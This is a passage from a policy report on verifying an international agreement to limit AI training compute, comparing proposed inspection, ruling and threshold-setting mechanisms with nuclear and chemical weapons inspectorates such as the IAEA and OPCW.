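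If the same ratio held for training, proving the whole run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days would take about 3.2 million H100s, compared with 3,200 for the training itself. Proving one randomly chosen segment in every thousand would still double the compute needed for the run. Speed-ups like those from the ZPrize competitions would help, but full proofs would still take far too much compute. For now, the proofs are better suited to small, important claims, such as the result of one safety test.

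### An experiment on leaks

All these methods reveal more than whether a party complied. Daley wants inspectors' evidence to be separable from everything else. He would have the technical body state exactly what each method may reveal, then test whether someone could learn more by asking repeated questions or by comparing the results with satellite images and job advertisements. He reports that researchers have so far measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but not in a whole system.

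American and Chinese engineers could test his demand together without using any real secrets. They would build a cluster of a few hundred chips in a third country and run only public models on it. One team would operate the cluster and sometimes hide a training run among inference jobs. A second would receive the inspectors' evidence and try to spot these runs. A third would receive the same evidence but act as spies, trying to work out facts the agreement did not entitle them to, such as the model's size, the number of customers or when chips had failed. Each team would have members from both countries.

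The organisers could try each method alone and then in combination. In 100 sessions, half with a hidden run, they would count missed runs and false alarms and record how long each warning took. If the inspectors found all 50 hidden runs, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that the inspectors would miss fewer than 6 per cent of similar runs. The organisers would measure leaks by comparing the spies' answers with those of people who had seen only public information.

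A method would meet Daley's demand if the inspectors did well and the spies did no better than the public group. If the spies improved whenever the inspectors did, the method would face the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, and a more sensitive sensor would not help. The spies should also get a second attempt a year later with newer software, to test Daley's worry about stored records.

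## What access earlier inspectorates had, and what they found

States have already admitted foreign inspectors to missile factories, uranium plants and chemical works, many of which held secrets unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors' findings depended largely on where they had a right to go.

### What states have agreed to

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does most of its work under standard agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Each country declares and keeps accounts of its nuclear material. Inspectors measure samples, check seals and cameras, and report how much material the country can't account for, with a margin of error. They usually give a week's notice of a routine visit, or 24 hours if the plant holds plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent.

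The agreements also protect the host country. Under the model text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Safeguards* (2026), a country can object to individual inspectors and can require them to read sensitive plant designs on its own premises. If it repeatedly rejects inspectors, the IAEA's board considers the matter. The country can also withdraw material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine fuel. A government might want a similar exemption for defence computing.

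An Additional Protocol, which countries accept voluntarily, lets inspectors look beyond declared material. They must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting an undeclared location, but two hours is enough for some visits to declared nuclear sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

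The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspected private chemical plants since 1997. It announces most industrial visits two to five days ahead. When the inspectors arrive, plant staff have up to three hours to brief them on safety and confidentiality before the inspection begins, according to the American Chemical Society.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted closer scrutiny in the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, recounts that 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Because Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that partly resembled the banned SS-20, the Americans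 could X-ray large loads and open a few missile containers each year. They couldn't tour the factory. Checking traffic at the gate worked because missiles had to pass through it, but similar checks could miss a model's weights, which can be sent out over a cable.

Even the INF Treaty limited inspectors to listed sites. The Reagan administration had called for inspections anywhere, but retreated in 1987 when it considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories and bases. New START later let each country visit the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors named the base after they arrived in the country, chose a missile there, and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

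The test-ban organisation's stations detect tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles. They picked up all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, including the first, a small one in 2006, when the network was only partly built.

| Regime | Where inspectors may go | Notice | Can the state refuse? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, ordinary safeguards | Declared nuclear material | Usually a week or 24 hours | Can reject named inspectors; visits elsewhere need its consent unless the board insists | Active, but shut out of most Iranian sites |
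| IAEA, Additional Protocol | Undeclared places too | 24 hours, sometimes two | Can restrict access, but must try to answer the question another way | Active where countries accept it |
| OPCW | Declared sites; any site after a challenge | Two to five days for most industry; 12 hours for a challenge | Can limit what inspectors see | Active; no challenge inspection so far |
| Test-ban organisation | Areas of up to 1,000 square kilometres, once the treaty takes effect | Inspectors arrive within six days of a request | No, once the treaty's council has approved | Most of the monitoring network works; no right to inspect yet |
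| INF Treaty | Listed missile sites and one factory gate in each country | 16 hours before arrival | No, within a yearly quota | Inspections ended in 2001 and the treaty in 2019 |
| New START | Listed bases | 32 hours before arrival | No, within a yearly quota | Visits stopped in 2020; the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 |

*Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes New START as the last binding transparency arrangement between the American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. The United States and Russia, which have the longest experience of inspecting each other's missiles, therefore no longer do so.

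### Patterns across 99 inspection mechanisms

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They used a database of arms-control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, describes how the database classifies the same 99 mechanisms, although the paper counts 31 agreements. The database records whether the parties inspect each other, create a new body or use an existing one, whether the agreement has two parties or more than two, and whether the mechanism grants access to particular items or a whole area. It also records the purpose of the check, such as confirming an initial declaration or answering a challenge.

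Bilateral treaties nearly always leave inspection to the parties, which carried out 58 of the 61 mechanisms in these treaties (95 per cent). In multilateral treaties, institutions carried out 18 of the 38 mechanisms (47 per cent), about ten times the bilateral rate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two countries can arrange to inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

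By contrast, they found that all ten promises not to interfere with another party's satellites or other national technical means appeared in bilateral treaties, as did all seven bans on concealment. Putting such promises in a multilateral AI treaty would be new, but it could let members keep watching power use and chip shipments from outside.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. They recommend the same approach for AI, with continuous monitoring of chips and electricity first and then visits to investigate anomalies.

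These figures count the mechanisms that negotiators wrote into treaties and do not show which ones caught cheating. Treaties with more mechanisms also count for more in the percentages. The same data led to different advice. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new multilateral inspectorate, while Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing AI laboratories under bilateral arrangements and build the multilateral institution later.

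Other work at the centre gives reason to doubt that a weapon's danger alone leads to inspection. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 128 treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. Treaties on the most dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8.

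START I (58.7), New START (56.8), INF (53.7) and the 2015 Iran deal (48.8) scored highest. Wan and colleagues chose how much each feature counts, so small differences between scores mean little. They attribute the high American-Soviet scores to political symmetry, since both sides had the incentive and means to demand strict checks. The United States and China might have similar symmetry in AI. However, none of the four agreements is still in force, despite close inspection.

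### Iraq before and after 1991

During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Iraq was also running a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of it in other buildings at the same centre. Inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to search an undeclared site.

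The inspectors had checked the accounts correctly but could not tell whether they were complete. An AI verification body that only compared chips with a government's declaration could likewise miss undeclared chips, even in a data centre its staff visited regularly.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to admit inspectors to any site. An IAEA team dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new UN commission took on chemical and biological weapons and missiles. They had their own aircraft and used intelligence from governments. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers kept inspectors out of a military site near Fallujah and fired warning shots as trucks drove away. The inspectors photographed the trucks, which were carrying equipment for enriching uranium. By the end of the year, they had uncovered most of the nuclear programme.

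Even with these powers, inspectors in Iraq missed important facts for years. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq handed over large quantities of documents and admitted that in 1990 it had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel the IAEA was already inspecting. It had planned to finish before anyone could react. Frequent inspections matter even at declared sites, because a government can decide to cheat between visits.

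Governments took six years to turn the lesson into a general rule. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) dates the preparatory stage to 1991–1996, and the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about undeclared as well as declared activities. The IAEA (2025) reported that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by June 2025, but only 144 of them also had Additional Protocols.

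Even in countries that accept the protocol, inspectors are slow to rule out hidden activity. According to the European Union, the IAEA had reached its broader conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, for 75 states and was still working on 63 others. If nuclear inspectors need years to do this in a cooperative country, an AI inspectorate is unlikely to do it in its first months.

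The Iraq inspections also show why rival states fear that inspectors will spy on them. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN commission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Neither the United States nor China would accept the search powers that the Security Council imposed on a defeated country, and the risk of such spying would give them more reason to refuse.

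### Iran under the 2015 deal and afterwards

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors could visit its main enrichment plant every day, instruments measured enrichment continuously, and the IAEA monitored the production of centrifuges, the spinning machines used for enrichment. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily. If inspectors suspected an undeclared site and Iran objected, the dispute could last up to 24 days before Iran had to let them in.

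Supporters of the deal defended this delay by pointing out that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. AI chips would leave no comparable trace unless engineers designed them to record their use. In 24 days, the 3,200 H100s in the earlier secret-run example could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the threshold for MIRI's ban.

While the deal held, IAEA reports repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its enrichment limits. Trump abandoned the deal in 2018, and when Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, inspectors quickly confirmed it. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the next year it removed monitoring cameras. The IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, but its inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement.

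IAEA inspectors could therefore estimate that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent typical of a bomb. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for safety. The day before the attacks began, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were about to visit. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

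Inspectors returned to Iran briefly. An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 set out procedures for visits, and by November inspectors had been to many of the undamaged sites, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that month. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, after the board passed a new resolution, according to the IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in Persian. In February 2026, Iran argued in a letter quoted by the IAEA (2026) that attacks and continuing threats had made "normal implementation of safeguards" legally untenable. A new war began later that month.

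Inspectors have seen very little since then. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that they visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility. The board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, for the first time in 20 years. In November, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not enter damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported.

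Grossi said the IAEA had been unable to track the uranium continuously for about 18 months. The agency aims to detect within a month the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb. The missing stock contains more than ten such quantities. The agency has concluded that nobody can rule out diversion by Iran, but not that it happened.

MIRI's draft treaty cites the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for enforcing AI limits by force. Those strikes also ended the inspections that outsiders had relied on to know where the uranium was. Bombing a suspicious data centre could likewise destroy the evidence of what its chips had been used for, and give the government a reason to stop declaring its other data centres.

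### The inspection that no state has requested

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused government must allow it. Under the convention's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. On paper, this is among the strongest access rights that the United States and China have both accepted.

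The convention still lets the host delay entry. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The host then has up to 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the site and another 72 hours to negotiate the boundary of the area. Inspectors might therefore not enter until 108 hours after they arrive, which is five days after the notice. That is about a day longer than the 3,000 hidden chips in the Brazilian example would need for a banned run.

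Inspectors can monitor the exits while they wait and check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private passenger cars. Someone could therefore leave with a model's weights on a disk in their pocket, whereas a chemical production line would be difficult to remove this way.

Once inside, the team works under managed access, which lets the host cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict sample tests to checking whether listed chemicals are present. The host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that hidden areas are not being used for banned activity. A chemist can still learn something from wipes or soil samples when the computers are off, but an AI inspector who could only count covered racks would learn almost nothing about what they had computed. An AI agreement would therefore need different managed-access rules, such as allowing the agreed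 verification device to keep running while the host protected everything else.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's early years. In April 2018, the United States and its allies launched air strikes after an alleged chemical attack in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

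Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that states avoid formal challenges when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. Russia protected Syria politically, but it could not have stopped an inspection by itself, because blocking one takes the votes of three-quarters of the council. States may also hold back because an accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the site, it might face an inspection in return, and a search that found nothing would help the accused government. The American or Chinese government would have the same reasons to hesitate before accusing the other of a secret training run.

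The unused challenge procedure may still deter some cheating, and the OPCW has other ways to resolve doubts. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the OPCW has successfully handled a range of shortcomings through measures from informal clarification to technical assistance. The OPCW's director-general can also start an investigation into serious allegations of chemical weapons use, and a team can deploy in less than 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). These investigations have been more useful than the challenge procedure, but they usually begin after a visible attack. A secret training run might have no victims or witnesses to report it.

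Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would remove one political obstacle, but the parties would have to agree on the trigger beforehand. A government that dislikes accusations might insist on a trigger so insensitive that it never sets off an inspection.

### Staff and money

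According to Nuclear Engineering International, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023 and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 locations. That is less than five inspector-days per check. The IAEA reported similar numbers of checks and locations for 2024. It spends about €160 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, plus voluntary contributions.

The OPCW has roughly 500 staff, around 100 of them inspectors, and an annual budget of more than €80 million. The test-ban organisation has about 300 staff and spends about $130 million a year, much of it on its monitoring stations. INF and New START had no international staff. Each country sent and paid for its own inspectors, mostly military officers and technical specialists.

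An AI body would have more trouble with salaries than with the number of inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Employing 250 people at $500,000 each would cost $125 million, which is close to the test-ban organisation's whole budget but only about the price of 4,000 H100s in 2025. Governments could afford this, but they might object to paying inspectors several times as much as their own officials.

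The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say has caused a loss of expertise. An AI body would lose knowledge even faster if its engineers left for the companies they had inspected, and it would have to stop them from taking those companies' secrets with them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Chemical inspections provide the best precedent for entering private property. According to the UK government (2016), inspectors at a British plant check that its declaration is accurate and its work is consistent with the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the United States, the government must give the owner and operator written notice before a challenge inspection, and may post the notice at the site if it can't reach them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). These procedures could be applied to data centres with little change. Chemical companies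 have been subject to these inspections for almost three decades, even though competitors would like to know what they make and how.

AI companies have more to lose from one leak than chemical companies do. A stolen chemical recipe may reveal one product, but someone who copies a model's weights can obtain most of what the developer spent years building. Because so much ability is concentrated in these models, a few companies also have unusual influence over security. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. An inspectorate would need the companies' cooperation as well as their governments' consent.

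Like AI chips, some of the equipment and materials that earlier inspectorates monitored have civilian uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast the chips with sarin, which has no civilian use, but centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, and some chemical ingredients of weapons also go into ordinary products. The OPCW even inspects plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment is versatile enough to make chemicals for weapons.

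Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors can usually determine compliance by measuring a physical property, such as whether uranium is enriched above the permitted level or whether a sample contains a listed chemical. A limit on total FLOP or on the number of chips gives AI inspectors something similar to measure, but a rule against dangerous capabilities does not.

Rapid change affects AI rules more than earlier inspection rules. The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. Procedures for counting chips might last for several years, since new chips will still need factories, serial numbers and electricity. Compute thresholds and methods for recognising training would become outdated sooner. A six-year delay in revising them, like the one between the discoveries in Iraq and the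 Additional Protocol, would be far too long.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes that suitable preparation could reduce the difficulties of verifying AI to a level that nuclear arms control has managed. Governments would have to develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and set up a partial system that they could expand quickly after a political breakthrough. The IAEA's experience in Iraq supports the second step, because the agency already had trained inspectors when the Security Council gave it wider powers.

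The nuclear comparison is weakest for the United States and China, the countries that matter most to an AI agreement. The IAEA's ordinary safeguards bind states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China chose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection, and no IAEA inspector checks how many weapons they have. An AI agreement would instead have to apply its strictest checks to these two countries. The INF and New START treaties show that leading powers can accept strict checks on their own forces, but China was not a party to either.

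## Who rules on a violation, and how quickly

Inspectors make technical findings, such as that the chips in one building performed 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training between March and May, within some margin of error. Even with good evidence, it takes a political ruling to decide whether a government has violated the agreement and what should follow.

### Findings and rulings

If an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the inspectors' 95 per cent margin of error is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP either way, a measurement of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would mean about an 84 per cent chance that the run broke the limit. Experts can calculate that probability, but they have no special knowledge of whether it is high enough to justify a response. A government might consider 84 per cent more than enough for a visit, too low for sanctions and far too low for an air strike. Negotiators could set a standard of proof for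 each response in advance.

Some technical questions also involve a choice. If two companies each train part of a model, someone has to decide whether that was one run or two. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from detecting a hidden cluster. Even counting FLOP needs a rule, because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit numbers, whichever is higher.

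Rules about dangerous abilities leave more room for argument. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views on who bears the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and he warns that a model's good score on a biology test does not prove the model could help an amateur build a weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require the developer to show that the model is safe, so unclear evidence would stop a training run that could continue under Righetti's assumption.

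For years in the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union disputed whether Soviet nuclear tests had broken a 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration reported, based on the strength of the tremors, that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the main Soviet test site carried tremors better than the rock in Nevada, so the American formula overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. The two countries had no neutral body to decide which formula was right, and that year each let the other measure an explosion at its test site.

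### Who holds each power

| Body | Who makes the finding | Who rules | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt agreement | Technical body; American and Chinese intelligence | United States and China, by consensus | No challenge inspection and no ruling, but a member may still act alone |
| Daley's model agreement | Joint secretariat | Not specified; the parties define serious breaches in advance | Not specified |
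| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National safety institutes | Institutes can pause a model; governments enforce | Each institute may judge differently |
| Certification of regulators | International AI Organization | The organisation certifies; states restrict trade | In the strong form, trade restrictions apply by default |
| IAEA | Inspectors and director-general | Board of 35 states, usually by simple majority | No ruling; ordinary inspections continue |
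| OPCW | Technical secretariat | Council of 41 states, by two-thirds | A challenge inspection goes ahead |
| Test-ban organisation | Supplies data and analysis | Each state judges what an event was; 30 of 51 council members can approve an inspection | No inspection |
| INF and New START | Each state | Each state | The dispute stays open |

A board that decides by majority vote can rule against a country that objects, but it may take years to do so. In November 2003 the IAEA's director-general reported that Iran had concealed work on uranium enrichment for 18 years. The board did not formally find Iran in breach until September 2005, when it voted 22 to one with 12 abstentions, and it referred the case to the Security Council the following February. Besides the inspectors' evidence, the board had to consider that a ruling might end the talks that Britain, France and Germany were holding with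 Iran for much of that time.

Governments can also let the experts decide who committed a violation. A joint UN and OPCW team had this power in Syria until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. The following June, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to give that power to the organisation's own staff. In April 2020 these investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks.

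### Breaking a deadlock between two parties

When two rivals run a body together, neither can outvote the other. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. A joint commission discussed it for years, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation only in 1989. The United States could wait for that admission because a radar takes years to build and can be dismantled afterwards. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, the treaty's commission could not settle the matter, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

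Under MIRI's draft, either country can stop a monitored run at a declared data centre by refusing to approve it. Either can also block a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, so the rules are stricter for operators who declare their data centres than for a government that hides one.

Adding a third party would help. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects under an agreement with both, so in a dispute, the evidence would not come only from the two countries. Under the 2015 Iran deal, five votes on an eight-member commission could settle a dispute over access, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a visit even by voting together. The United States and its European partners held the other five seats, so China would probably refuse a similar arrangement for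 AI.

A tribunal of one American, one Chinese and a chair from a third country would be more balanced, but the two governments would have to agree on the chair, and either could block the appointment. This happened at the World Trade Organization, whose members appoint appeal judges by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear an appeal. An AI agreement would need a way to replace a chair without both countries' consent at the time, for instance by drawing lots from a list they had approved earlier.

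The other remedy is a default rule, which determines the outcome if there is no agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one for challenge inspections, as the previous section described, and the Iran deal had one for sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

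MIRI's draft could copy this by letting a challenge inspection proceed unless both council members voted to stop it. The main danger is that a government would demand inspections merely to disrupt or spy on its rival, though the draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year for each country, which would limit this abuse. Under the new voting rule, neither Washington nor Beijing could by itself block an inspection on its own territory, and perhaps neither would accept that.

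### An illustrative timetable

The following timetable is invented, but the steps and their lengths would not be unusual for an international body. A developer begins a secret 90-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP the day after its government files a monthly report.

| Step | Time taken | Day on which it ends | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next monthly report | 30 days | 30 | 33 per cent |
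| Analysis by staff | 14 days | 44 | 49 per cent |
| Arranging access | 30 days | 74 | 82 per cent |
| Ruling | 30 days | 104 | 100 per cent, two weeks earlier |

If the run began in the middle of the reporting month instead, the ruling would come on day 89, with one day of training left. A developer with twice as many chips would finish in 45 days, the day after the staff completed their analysis. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the original run would pass it on day 9.

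Faster meetings would help only partly. MIRI's draft sets short deadlines for the accused government but none for the Executive Council to decide whether to inspect. The test-ban treaty would give its council 96 hours for that decision. Scher and colleagues hope their timetable is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before attacking a data centre. But the council's decision is the slowest step, and without a deadline for it, a government that feared a dangerous run might not wait.

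Some steps therefore have to happen without a meeting. The staff would have to receive records of chip use continuously, and software would have to flag anything suspicious. The agreement would also need an automatic hold that stops a suspected run until there is a ruling. If the software raised an alarm after one day and the staff took three more to check it, a hold on day 4 would stop the run at about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Arranging access and reaching a ruling could still take two months, but the run would remain stopped during that time. The body would also have to seal the logs and the partly trained model, or the developer could take the model elsewhere and continue training it.

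Inspectors could enforce a hold without shutting down the building by slowing the links between groups of chips, which would let the company keep serving customers. Scher and colleagues also mention chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely, switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. These mechanisms would work faster than any inspector, but they would also let one country threaten services that the other's hospitals and banks depend on. An outsider who stole the codes could do the same.

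False alarms could quickly make holds unpopular. If each of the world's roughly 500 data centres above 10 megawatts had one false alarm every two years, the staff would handle about five holds a week. A site that rents out 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would lose $4.8 million for each day it was completely idle. Governments could pay compensation from a common fund, and the staff could lift a hold as soon as the operator produced a satisfactory record. Even with these measures, the agreement should set how many false alarms to tolerate for each real violation caught, because that choice is political.

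None of this applies to an undeclared site, where catching a violation depends on a tip and on how soon inspectors can get in. Granting access by default would save the month spent getting permission.

### Why a late ruling is worth less

A ruling on a stockpile stays useful over time because inspectors can still count and destroy the stockpile, even if it has been moved. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes, some of them decades old.

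A finished model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, is a 400-gigabyte file. It fits on one disk and takes less than six minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. The developer can hand over a copy and swear that it was the only one, but inspectors can't check this. One server with eight H100s can hold the model in memory, so a hidden copy could also run on a cluster too small for MIRI's register.

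After a training run, the body could still restrict further training and keep the model off monitored data centres, which would stop the violator from running millions of copies. Penalties might deter the next developer. But a ruling after the run would come too late if the fear was that the model itself would be dangerous or would give one country a lasting lead.

### How fast the threshold goes out of date

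A fast ruling also needs the right threshold, and a fixed one loosens as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

compute needed = original compute ÷ gᵗ

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. A developer could then build the forbidden model and stay well within the limit.

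The rate is uncertain. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, who estimated that the compute needed halves about every eight months. Their range of five to 14 months corresponds to a yearly factor between 1.8 and 5.3. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed a factor of about four. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress cited an estimate of at least ten.

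| Yearly fall | Compute needed after two years | Time until it falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the 2024 range) | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About four years |
| Threefold (assumed by MIRI) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 25 months |
| Fourfold (Amodei's guess) | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 20 months |
| Tenfold (cited by the Institute for Progress) | 10²³ FLOP | 12 months |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and his co-authors measured how well models predict text, which misses improvements made after the first stage of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and others, questions whether a single rate exists. It found that improvements helping models of every size together explain less than a hundredfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage grew with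 the size of the run. If that pattern continues, a limit at 10²² FLOP would become outdated more slowly than one at 10²⁵.

Gains after the first stage of training make the problem worse. Tom Davidson and others, in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), examined techniques such as teaching a model to use tools or choosing the best of several answers. Most techniques improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Any extra training a technique required typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run. A fivefold gain on top of two years of threefold annual progress would reduce the 10²⁵ FLOP in the example to about 2 × 10²³, if the two gains did not overlap.

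Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count compute used after the first stage, including inference. Leaving it out gives developers a reason to shift compute to later stages. But if all inference counts, a model could cross the threshold just by being popular. A model with 200 billion weights uses about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so at 100 billion tokens a day its customers would use 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight months, though the model had not changed. It would make more sense to count all training and limit only the inference used on a single task, but inspectors would then need to know what each task was.

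### Staff, council or formula

The staff could move the threshold fastest. MIRI's technical body would test models made in permitted runs to learn what each amount of compute can now achieve, and would watch for new prompting methods that make old models more capable, so it could be the first to notice that a limit had become too loose. National laws already leave such changes to officials. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gives the job to the EU AI Office, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

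An official who can change the threshold can make a company's planned training run illegal overnight, and the evidence for doing so may be secret. Staff might be too lenient if they expect to work in the industry later, or forbid harmless work if they fear catastrophe. MIRI's draft guards against this by limiting emergency changes to 30 days, but either country could then restore the old threshold by withholding its consent, even if the danger was real.

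A council has more legitimacy but is slower. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed include a yearly meeting of governments in Geneva, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it drops by about a third in two months and by 90 per cent between annual meetings. International bodies rarely move as fast as Heim and Koessler suggest. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add that family of chemicals to its list, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Over the same period, a FLOP limit would become almost twelve times too loose if the compute needed fell threefold a year.

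If the council deadlocks and the compute limit stays the same while training methods improve, the agreement would permit more capable models every month. The country that gains most from this can block a change by refusing to vote for it.

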